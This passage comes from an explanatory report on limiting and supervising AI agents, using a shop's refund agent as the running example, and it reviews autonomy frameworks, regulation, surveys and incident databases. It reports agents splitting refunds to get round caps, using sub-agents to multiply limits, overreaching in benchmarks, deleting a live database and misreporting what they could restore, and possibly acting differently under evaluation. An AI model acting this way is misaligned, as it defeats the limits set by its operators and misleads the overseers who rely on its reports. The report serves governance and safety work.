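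Following this literally would require the clerk to approve every email and probably every refund, and the agent would do little more than write drafts. One compromise is to hold each refund for a day, so the manager can cancel a bad batch in the morning. Another is available in Anthropic's Cowork, where the user can let the agent read and change the files in a folder but not delete them, although the agent could still overwrite a file with something useless.

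Limits on totals work best for money because money adds up. A shop that loses $2,000 has lost the same amount whether it came from 20 refunds or 200. If the shop lets the agent read only 20 customer records a night, the worst case is harder to state, because one leaked record could do more damage than the other 19.

Sub-agents can also defeat a limit on total refunds. Suppose the complaints agent starts ten sub-agents, each with its own nightly limit of $2,000. This follows the rule about shrinking authority, because no sub-agent can make a payment that the complaints agent couldn't make, but together they can pay out $20,000 a night. Either the payment service has to count all their refunds toward one total, or the complaints agent has to divide its own limit among them.

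### Two meanings of "shifting risk"

Saying that a boundary shifts risk can mean that the same harm reappears elsewhere, as when the shop's agent splits a forbidden refund into two smaller ones. It can also mean that the boundary blocks much of the harm, so that nearly all the remaining incidents involve permitted actions. In the second case the organization is better off, because there is less harm overall.

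Suppose that an agent with no boundary does 100 harmful things a month. Of these, 40 are within the scope the organization is about to set, and 60 are outside it. The table shows three things that might happen once the boundary is in place:

| Situation | Harm inside the scope | Harm outside the scope | Total | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boundary | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| It blocks 54, and none reappear | 40 | 6 | 46 | 87% |
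| It blocks 47, and all reappear inside | 87 | 13 | 100 | 87% |
| It blocks 90%, none reappear, and the agent does five times the work | 200 | 30 | 230 | 87% |

In all three cases, the share of harm inside the scope rises from 40% to 87%, but total harm falls by more than half in one, stays the same in another and more than doubles in the third. The share alone is not enough to tell whether the boundary helped. It would rise to 100% if the boundary blocked every harmful action outside the scope, but also if the boundary moved all of that harm inside.

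The earlier formula for the share of harm a boundary blocks was b = u e, where u is the share of harmful actions outside the scope and e is the share of those that enforcement stops. If a share m of the stopped actions reappear inside the scope, the boundary really prevents only

b = u e (1 − m).

When m is zero, none of the harm the boundary blocks shifts to permitted actions, but the harm agents already do through those actions remains. When m is one, all of the blocked harm shifts to permitted actions, so the boundary prevents no harm, however many actions it blocks.

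The cases in this section suggest that m depends on whether the agent can do the same harm in another permitted way. An HR agent that has no write access to the pay database, directly or through another agent, can't change a salary, so m should be close to zero. An agent can easily split a large refund into smaller ones, so m could be close to one if the only limit is a cap on each payment. Adding a nightly total or a limit of one refund per order lowers m. With Replit's separate databases, m is somewhere in between, because a destructive change can still get through at the publishing step. Removing a capability is therefore more likely to reduce total harm than limiting the size of an action that the agent can repeat.

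The shop can estimate m from its payment records. If the payment service refuses a $150 refund and the same customer receives two $75 refunds within the hour, the harm has moved to actions the agent is allowed to take, which isn't the case if the agent sends the request to the manager instead. Payment records wouldn't show other kinds of compensation, such as discount codes, so the shop would have to check for those too.

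To find out whether total harm has fallen, the shop also has to recheck a random sample of completed refunds from before and after it set the boundary. It should compare the loss per complaint and the total loss.

Risk can also grow when the organization widens the boundary. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. It says better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing as access expands. If failures become ten times rarer but each does 20 times as much damage, the expected loss doubles. The shop's manager might likewise raise the nightly total from $2,000 to $10,000 after a quiet month. The agent would be no more likely to make a mistake, but a bad night could cost five times as much.

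## Matching the level of autonomy to the boundary

One month without problems is weak evidence for raising the refund agent's nightly limit from $2,000 to $10,000. The shop's manager still needs a way to decide how closely to supervise the agent and when to change that. Researchers and governments have published frameworks for this decision, and most treat an agent's permissions and its supervision as separate settings.

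### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without its user. It describes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The shop examples here are this report's own.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The clerk settles each complaint and has the agent find the order |
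| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The clerk and the agent divide up the day's complaints |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | The agent asks whether this customer should get a refund or a replacement |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | The agent decides on a refund and the clerk clicks yes or no |
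| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can switch the agent off | The agent settles every complaint by itself |

A level 3 agent asks the user an open question, while a level 4 agent makes a choice and asks the user to confirm it. The difference matters because people reject plans far more readily than they refuse permission prompts. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at level 4. They also note that if a user approves with a simple click, a level 4 agent carries about the same risk as a level 5 agent. By that reasoning, a shop whose clerk approves everything is effectively running a level 5 agent, regardless of the level stated in its policy.

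Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined. They illustrate this by describing how one research agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at each of the five levels.

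They are cautious about level 5, where they think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow an exception for an agent in a closed environment, such as a sandbox, whose actions can't affect the outside world. This supports the case for boundaries, but only ones much tighter than the shop's. The refund agent doesn't qualify because its refunds take money out of the shop's account and its emails reach customers.

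### Wide access with approval, narrow access without

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which is its capacity to carry out what it intends. Agency depends heavily on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

The shop could build two different agents. One can refund any amount, change prices and email anyone, but the clerk has to approve each action. This agent has wide access and little autonomy, so the shop's safety depends on how many bad requests the clerk catches. The other has full autonomy but can only look up where a parcel is and copy the delivery date into the order record, so the worst it can do is record wrong delivery dates.

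It's harder to choose a level of autonomy for the actual refund agent. Its access is narrow, but it can still do harm by issuing a refund nobody is owed. So a tight boundary isn't enough to settle an agent's level. The shop also has to consider what harm the agent could do within that boundary, and whether anyone could undo it.

The answer can differ by action, which suggests choosing a level of autonomy for each action instead of one for the whole agent. The shop might let the agent read orders unsupervised, require a click to approve refunds above $50, and leave decisions about repeat complainers to the clerk.

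### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. Adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment would require renewal, so the certified level would apply only to the permissions the agent had when it was certified.

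One proposed test for assigning an autonomy level starts with the agent attempting a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a person helps a little by approving or rejecting actions, then helps more in each later round until the agent succeeds often enough. The least help the agent needs to reach the threshold determines its level.

This test measures how much help an agent needs to finish its work, not how much supervision it needs to avoid harm. Agents in AuthorizationBench often overreached while finishing their tasks, and such an agent could complete every task without help and earn a level 5 rating. To be useful for safety, the test would also have to count unauthorized actions.

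### What governments and expert groups ask for

Two documents from Singapore have similar names but different origins. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers, companies and government institutes, produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which includes ten principles for managing agents. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that Singapore introduced the framework at the World Economic Forum.

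The Consensus makes least privilege its first principle. It recommends that developers grant permissions for the current task instead of permanently to the agent, adjust them as the task changes, and require explicit authorization for any increase. Human oversight is a separate principle. A record of reliable work can reduce it, so that more autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default", but narrower permissions don't. An organization that halved its agent's access would therefore still need performance data before it dropped any approvals.

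IMDA's framework also calls for both. According to FutureCIO, one of its four parts covers limits on an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and another covers checkpoints that require human approval. Conventus Law's *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems* lists least-privilege access and human approval before sensitive actions, and adds that approval requests should be easy to digest. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) notes that people must be able to override, intercept or review an agent's actions, especially those that could have a material real-world effect. IMDA concedes that continuous oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale.

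MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* also warns about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. This complicates the Consensus's approach, because the good record that justifies fewer approvals also makes people less careful. The shop can partly avoid the problem by checking randomly chosen refunds instead of relying on the clerk's impression that the agent has been doing well.

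Of the three, only the EU AI Act is law. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants but probably not a refund agent. Developers must design these systems so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure, and can disregard, override or reverse their output. Article 14 doesn't mention least privilege, and narrow permissions don't exempt a high-risk system from oversight. But oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, level of autonomy and context, so narrow permissions could justify a lighter form. A level 5 agent whose only control is an off switch probably wouldn't comply, because switching it off doesn't reverse what it has already done.

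Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company planning around the article should confirm which date is in force.

None of the three lets an organization replace oversight with permissions. But permissions still affect how much oversight is needed, since an agent that can't change prices never needs approval for a price change. Approvals only decrease when sensitive actions are removed altogether, so hiding a few folders from the refund agent wouldn't reduce them if it could still take the same sensitive actions.

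### Least autonomy

Least privilege applies to one program at a time, and so can miss what several agents could do together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a stricter condition that covers groups of agents. It starts with a map of the company as a tree, with the whole company at the top, divisions below it, and individual resources such as files and queues at the bottom. The distance between actions a and b on two different resources is

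d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's invented company, a sensitive resource in Finance and one in Engineering belong to the same division at depth 1, so their distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two that have only the company in common are 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88, apart. An agent whose actions are far apart holds authority over parts of the company that would normally be separate.

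The theory then maps which agents can influence which. Agent U can influence agent V if U can write something that V reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The link counts only if the distance between their actions reaches a threshold, θ, which the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself plus everything that agents it can influence, directly or through others, can do. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

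- No agent's effective autonomy includes two actions farther apart than a set limit.
- The company has explicitly allowed every link that counts.
- No pair of agents can combine in a forbidden way, for instance when one can influence another that approves its requests.

At the shop, the complaints agent might write case notes that an approvals agent reads before releasing refunds above $100. Each agent's permissions look reasonable, and neither can make a large refund alone. But the complaints agent can slant its notes, and an instruction planted in a customer's message could also cause the notes to be slanted. Parisel's example includes a similar pair, in which both agents stay within the individual limit but the combination still fails.

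Parisel proves that the distance measure is consistent, in that for any three resources, the distance between two of them is never greater than the larger of their distances to the third. He also proves that lowering θ, or adding agents to a group, never removes a forbidden combination. These proofs don't show that systems meeting the conditions cause less harm, and the only application is to an invented company with ten agents.

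The theory also depends on somebody drawing the map correctly and choosing sensible limits. If the shop keeps the case notes and the large refunds in one small department, the distance between them could fall below θ, and the analysis would miss the pair. Two actions on the same resource always have a distance of zero, so reading a database and deleting it count as equally close. The model also leaves out time and repetition, so 400 wrong refunds count the same as one. Parisel lists operation severity and action sequences among the limitations and presents the theory as a way to find setups that need review.

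Despite its name, the theory doesn't cover how closely a person should supervise an agent. Parisel uses "autonomy" to mean the reach of an agent's authority, which is closer to what Feng and colleagues call agency. A company could meet all three conditions and still have to decide whether a person should approve refunds.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

A permission can stop being justified even if nobody changes it. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 500 past complaints about kettles and lamps, then starts selling clothes. The test results are still genuine, but they provide little information about whether the agent can judge a complaint that a coat doesn't fit.

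Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds a system around this distinction. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X_t),

where X_t is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The evidence that counts supports claims, such as "this agent trades safely without supervision". A written policy translates the supported claims into what the agent may do now, which can never exceed a ceiling that the principal has set. If a claim loses its support, the agent's authority shrinks, and it can grow again when the support returns.

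Shajari tested a prototype in trading software with a simulated broker. The principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and under normal conditions the policy allowed the agent to place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered, the system removed the agent's permission to trade live and cut its limit to $1,000. The agent could then only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. The system restored the agent's earlier authority when the market returned to normal. The model, its tools and its credentials stayed the same throughout.

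The agent's authority depends on the policy as much as on the evidence. Given the same facts, a more tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live with a $5,000 limit. Changing a dashboard's color theme, an irrelevant detail, did not affect the agent's authority.

The prototype also handles outdated approvals. Each change in authority gets a new number, and each approved action carries the number that was current when the system approved it. When an order arrived with an old number, the gateway rejected it before it reached the broker. The shop would need something similar if it lowered the refund limit at noon, because refunds approved at 11:59 might still be waiting in a queue.

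These tests show that the software follows its rules in the cases Shajari chose, but not that the rules prevent bad trades. Shajari also developed the framework, prototype and tests in the same project. The design assumes that the agent can't tamper with the system, that somebody has listed which evidence depends on which conditions, and that monitoring detects when those conditions change. If nobody tells the system that the shop now sells clothes, the agent keeps its full authority. Shajari acknowledges that an agent might behave differently in an evaluation than at work, in which case valid and applicable evidence would still be misleading.

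### How Claude Code users extend autonomy

People often extend autonomy informally. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes how people used Claude Code and its other services in late 2025 and early 2026, before automated review became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

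More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they keep overseeing the agent but shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. By contrast, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes that, in the same data, experienced users don't intervene much more often.

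Users seem to interrupt mostly to help get the work done. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was that the agent was about to do something dangerous. Like the approval rate for permission prompts, the interruption rate doesn't measure what share of harmful actions users caught.

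The experienced users are an unusual group as well. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had a bad accident may have stopped using it much earlier. The heavy users may also have been doing harder work, which needs more correction. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code's settings at the time pushed newcomers toward manual approval.

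The study does not compare how much autonomy users granted with how tightly they had limited the agent's access. It shows that users give agents more freedom as they gain experience, but not that they set better boundaries first. Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls through its API came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Anthropic treats such figures with caution because Claude classified the calls and tended to overestimate human involvement.

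People were also less involved in more complex work, taking some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks are also riskier, this is the opposite of what most frameworks recommend. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may account for more of the complex tasks. The agent partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

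Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, but almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test work and undo it. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the shop's agent does for every complaint. When it settles the complaint about the cracked kettle, it makes three tool calls, and two of them (the payment and the email) are hard to take back. A shop that gave its agent as much freedom as programmers give theirs would be far less able to correct the agent's mistakes.

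Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. It says that requiring approval each time would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, but it fits the evidence on permission prompts, and neither the Singapore documents nor Article 14 requires approval of every action.

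### When to widen autonomy and when to withdraw it

Shajari compares a new agent to a new employee, who starts with limited, reversible work and gets more responsibility after doing it well. An agent might begin in a simulation, then make real decisions that nobody carries out, then handle small amounts, and only later approach its upper limit. Promotion could require a minimum period of observation, tests under unusual conditions, no serious violations and a person's approval. The plan is reasonable but untested, because the prototype's tests covered the loss and recovery of authority but not this gradual expansion.

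Two of its rules would help the shop. The first is that the agent must not judge its own record, so the evidence should come from payment logs or human review, not the agent's summaries. The second is that the shop should widen one permission at a time, because a good record with $30 refunds is not evidence that the agent can handle $100 refunds or decide when to close a customer's account.

Some simple statistics show how long a good record has to be. If a share p of refunds are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n refunds contains no wrong ones is

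(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1%, this falls to 5% when n is about 300. So if the manager checks 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds nothing wrong, the true rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the manager would need to check about 3,000. A month without reported problems doesn't count toward either number if nobody checked any refunds. The calculation also assumes that the manager can recognize a wrong refund, which is difficult when a customer has lied convincingly.

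Withdrawing autonomy should take less evidence than granting it, because wrongly trusting an agent can do more harm than wrongly restricting one. If the shop restricts a good agent for a week, some customers wait longer, but if it fails to restrict a bad one for a week, it could lose $2,000 every night. Shajari suggests that demotion may need to be faster than promotion, with a waiting period so that the agent doesn't switch back and forth between levels.

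The shop should also reduce the agent's autonomy when the basis for it changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. A new model, tool or type of product, or a revised returns policy, can make the earlier 300 checks irrelevant. The shop can restrict the agent without stopping it completely. The Singapore Consensus describes graduated measures, such as slowing the agent's tool calls, then cutting off sensitive resources, and finally shutting it down. It also recommends that the controls for stopping an agent work independently of the agent, so it can't interfere with them.

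### The work that remains

An organization that stops approving each step still has to set the scope, handle exceptions, audit completed work and recover from mistakes. Only some of this work grows with the number of actions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's agent handles 100 refund requests a day. Five exceed its limit and go to the manager, who spends six minutes on each, or half an hour in total. The manager also spends an hour a day checking 15 random refunds, which gives a sample of 300 after 20 working days. If the agent then handles 500 requests a day, 25 go to the manager and take two and a half hours. The random checks still take an hour, because the sample needed to estimate an error rate hardly depends on the total number of refunds. But the shop may want a lower error rate at the higher volume, and it would need a larger sample to show that the rate was lower.

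The exceptions are also harder than the cases the clerk used to see, because the agent has already settled the easy ones. If most of the exceptions are legitimate, the manager will be tempted to raise the limit until there are no more exceptions, so the shop should keep a record of the ones it refuses.

Setting an agent's scope is never quite finished, so someone needs to be responsible for it. In the Consensus, the developer builds the limits, the company using the agent configures them for its own work, and the cloud provider supplies the isolated environment. A small business that buys a ready-made agent may assume the vendor has done all three.

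Recovery is the easiest part to neglect because it isn't needed on a normal day. Before giving the agent more autonomy, the shop should know who can cancel a pending payment, how to find every customer affected by a mistake, and how to restore the order records. It should also test the procedure once instead of relying on the agent's account of what it can restore, because the agent's account was wrong in the Replit case.

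## Incident records and surveys of organizations

Before relying on a boundary, the shop's manager could check whether companies that give their agents less access also have fewer incidents. That comparison would provide evidence from real work, which most of the experiments so far can't. Several surveys and databases are relevant, but only one survey compares companies by how much access they grant.

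### Teleport's comparison

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) covers 205 security chiefs, architects and engineers at companies with 500 to more than 10,000 employees. Teleport, which sells software that controls which people and programs can reach a company's systems, commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview them by telephone in December 2025.

Interviewers asked companies whether their AI systems got more or less access than a person doing the same task would. AI got slightly more at 51% of companies and significantly more at 19%. Teleport found that 76% of companies with "over-privileged" AI had experienced an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those with least privilege, a ratio of about 4.5.

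Teleport describes the over-privileged group as companies whose AI has more access than it needs, which is not quite what the interviewers asked. But if the 70% who answered "more than a person" had an incident rate of 76%, and the other 30% had a rate of 17%, the overall rate would be

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%.

Teleport reports 59% for the whole sample, so it probably formed the groups from the answers to that question. "Least privilege" would then mean only that an agent gets no more access than an employee would. That is a weak standard, because employees often have far more access than they use.

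The match also suggests that the two rates include suspected incidents, since only 35% of companies had confirmed one and another 24% suspected one. Some incidents may not have involved an agent, because the survey's definition of AI in infrastructure also covers compliance automation and incident detection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

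The gap is too large to be chance, even though 17% represents only about ten companies. But Teleport also found that companies that felt confident about their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, and confidence itself is unlikely to cause many incidents. *2026 Research* (Pitts, 2026), a post on Teleport's blog, suggests that confident companies are more likely to have deployed complex agents without securing them properly.

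Pitts writes that least privilege can reduce incident rates "by up to 4.5x", and Teleport (2026) said in a press release that over-privileged systems "drive" the higher rate. A single round of interviews can show that broad access and incidents are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Companies that grant broad access may also have deployed more complex agents, for example, which Pitts doesn't consider.

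### Surveys that don't make the comparison

A survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents and other software, covered 202 IT and security leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. TechInformed reports that at 65% of companies, an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access. The action had a measurable impact at 29% of companies, and the other 36% caught it before it did material harm.

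Only 33% of the companies limited new agents to the access their task required, but 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. This mismatch weakens Teleport's comparison too, because it also relied on people's own descriptions of their agents' access.

Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* attributes the incidents to the gap between confidence and practice. But the two totals, 65% of companies with out-of-scope actions and 33% with least privilege, don't show how much the two groups overlap. The incident rate among companies without least privilege could have been anywhere from 48%, if every least-privilege company had an agent act out of scope, to 97%, if none did. EMA would have to publish the incident rate for each group to settle this.

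Illumio, which sells tools for dividing a network into isolated parts, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 70% of organizations now delegate to AI some decisions that needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, adds that 84% claimed visibility into how AI reached their data and systems, so respondents reported much more oversight when the question was general than when it was specific.

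In the same survey, 69% considered it more important to restrict an AI system's access than to anticipate every possible danger. But only 25% named defining permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. He said companies plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

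Other security companies have paid for similar surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, ran one commissioned by Zenity and another sponsored by Token Security. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, describes a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix. The share of organizations reporting trouble varies widely, partly because the surveys counted different things:

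| Sponsor | What counted | Share of organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Teleport | A confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% |
| Cequence Security | An agent acting outside its scope or authorized access | 65% |
| Token Security | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Illumio | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | 76% |
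| Trellix | "Insider risk" from agents | 95% |

Illumio's 76% includes companies where AI only made a recommendation that would have created a risk if followed. All six sponsors sell products meant to reduce the problem they measured. This gives the sponsors a reason to prefer broad definitions, though it doesn't make the answers false.

In the survey for Token Security, 66% of organizations said that clear guardrails defined their agents' boundaries, and 65% had an incident. At least 31% must have had both, so stated boundaries don't prevent every incident, though the incident rate might have been higher without them.

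The surveys also contain little about how much useful work the agents did. In Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent*, 81% of respondents said that auditing and monitoring agents currently takes more time than the agents save. If that is right, many companies that no longer approve each action still spend that time supervising agents in other ways.

### What else could explain the gap

A company that runs more agents has more chances for one of them to go wrong. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of causing an incident in a year, the chance that the company has at least one is

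1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If every agent has the same 2% chance of an incident, a company with nine agents has a 17% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 71 agents has a 76% chance. These match the rates Teleport reported for its two groups. Teleport didn't publish the number of agents per company, and some companies in its sample were more than 20 times the size of others. The over-privileged group would need nearly eight times as many agents as the other group to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could explain part of it.

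*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* gives a more general test of how strong a hidden cause would have to be. For an observed risk ratio RR, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses a measure called the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Teleport's ratio of 4.5 gives an E-value of about 8.4. This means a hidden factor could explain the whole gap if it were 8.4 times as common among the over-privileged companies and made an incident 8.4 times as likely. If one of those ratios were lower, the other would have to be higher. Several weaker factors could also explain the gap together. It is therefore fairly likely that some of the gap is real, if the companies described their access and their incidents accurately.

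Incidents may have changed how respondents described their agents' access. Someone whose agent has just deleted a database is more likely to conclude that it had too much access than someone with an identical agent and no accident. The E-value doesn't account for this effect of incidents on survey answers. Incidents can also bias the results in the other direction. A company that tightens its permissions after an incident would appear in the survey as a least-privilege company with an incident, which makes least privilege look worse than it is.

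Incident rates are also hard to interpret because a company careful enough to define narrow scopes probably also tests its agents, separates its databases and trains its staff. Some of its low incident rate would be due to those habits, so a careless company that copied only the scopes would benefit less.

But careful companies also keep better logs, and so find more of their incidents. Suppose one company has tight scopes and its agents do 10 harmful things a year, of which it notices 8. Another has loose scopes and poor logs, and its agents do 20 harmful things, of which it notices 6. The first company reports more incidents although it has half as many. This could easily happen, because 46% of the companies in EMA's survey couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done over the past 30 days. The 17% rate in Teleport's least-privilege group might understate the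 benefit of tight scopes, if those companies were better at noticing incidents.

Agents with more access may also do different work. An agent that only looks up parcels needs little access and has few chances to do harm, while one that repairs live systems needs a lot of access and does difficult work. Cutting the second agent's access to match the first's wouldn't necessarily give it the same incident rate, because the repairs would still need doing. Teleport found incident rates of 84% in financial services and 44% in manufacturing, and suggests the reason is that financial companies are further along in using AI, not that they are less secure. It doesn't report a comparison of companies in the same industry with different levels of access.

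### Collections of cases

Case collections avoid the vague definitions in surveys because each entry describes a particular event. One of the largest comes from Cyera, a data security company. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 records from incident databases, research, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude to sort the records and then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

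It is hard to tell how many of these incidents resulted from excessive access. Halamish and Tokarev put 59 incidents in a category for poor access control, bypassed guardrails and agents that acquired extra privileges. This category combines companies that never set a boundary with companies whose agents got around one, though the two problems call for different remedies. Another 22 incidents involved exposed data, and 137 involved damage such as deletions and financial losses. The three counts add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference.

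The categories also mix causes with results. The 65 deletions count as damage, but narrower credentials might have prevented many of them, such as the nine-second deletion of a company's database and backups. The number of cases that depended on excessive access could therefore be well above 59, or it could be lower, because some of the 59 agents may have needed the access they misused.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalog of 487 records built specifically for agent failures. The catalog has a field for how much privilege the agent's tools had, but too few sources reported this for the researchers to analyze it. For the same reason, they left out the question of whether controls had worked. So the catalog, though designed to record the mechanism of each failure, can't be used to determine what share of failures excessive access caused.

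How events come to light also affects the totals:

| How the event came to light | Records | Real harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack seen in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A vulnerability reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| A demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, real harm occurred in 8% of records for agents that needed approval and 54% of records for fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this difference doesn't show an effect of autonomy. Most records of agents that needed approval were vulnerabilities or demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm. Only two came from actual attacks or failures, compared with 33 for the fully autonomous agents.

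Public databases also miss most harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an event must pass. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it and report it, and then the database's maintainers have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half the events that reached each filter passed it, 1.6% would enter the database. Dramatic harm to vocal, English-speaking victims is more likely to be included, while a shop's loss of $1,900 a night to wrong refunds probably wouldn't be.

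The databases then sort the reports they receive differently. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) narrowed 3,754 records from two public databases to 695 incidents involving agents, twice the number in Cyera's collection. OECD's monitor counts *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) as an incident, although the entry describes a general trend across companies and its summary was written by AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cautions that such collections usually reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur.

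### Why a count isn't a rate

Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show whether narrow access is safer, because comparing incident rates also requires knowing how many agents have narrow access. Suppose 27% of incidents involve excessive access, as in 59 of the 218 cases that Cyera sorted. Agents with excessive access would then cause incidents at more than three times the rate of other agents if they made up 10% of all deployed agents, but at about a sixth of the rate if they made up 70%.

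Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many agents were in use. Cyera found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which Halamish and Tokarev link to the spread of coding agents. If the number of agents grew faster than the number of cases, each agent became less likely to cause one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, compares an index of AI incidents with AI usage to try to account for this growth. According to the paper, press attention can grow along with usage and inflate the number of reported incidents, and reporting may later decline as AI becomes routine. The index also doesn't separate agents by how much access they have.

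### Rebuilding reported incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) turns reported incidents into experiments, which avoids the problem that incident records don't count the runs in which no harm occurred. Its system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds an incident offline in two versions that differ only in the reported cause. Researchers then run current models on both and use ordinary software to check whether the harm occurred. For the deletion of Replit's database, software tests use the live database in the first version and a temporary one in the second.

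Current models deleted the live records in about half of the runs of the first version and in none of the 15 runs of the second. Across 108 such replications, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% when the cause blamed for it was absent.

This is much better evidence of cause than a survey because both versions use the same task and model. It also supports the emphasis on ordinary work over attacks. Of the 72 incidents that did real harm, 62 had no attacker, and all five models caused more harm in replications without an attacker than in those with planted instructions. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping credentials for live systems out of an agent's reach.

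The 18% to 33% doesn't measure the effect of tighter scopes, because the blamed cause isn't always excessive access. The near-zero rate in the second version is also partly by design, since the researchers checked that even a model told to act recklessly couldn't cause the reported harm there. This design is reasonable for testing whether the report blamed the right cause, but it leaves out harm that shifts to other actions and useful work that a real boundary would block. The rates also don't apply to everyday tasks, because the incidents were ones that somebody had already reported.

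The project also shows how unreliable the underlying reports can be. Of 253 incident records, 76 needed a correction, two conflicted with their sources and seven couldn't be confirmed. One of the two was a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation found human error.

### A study that would settle it

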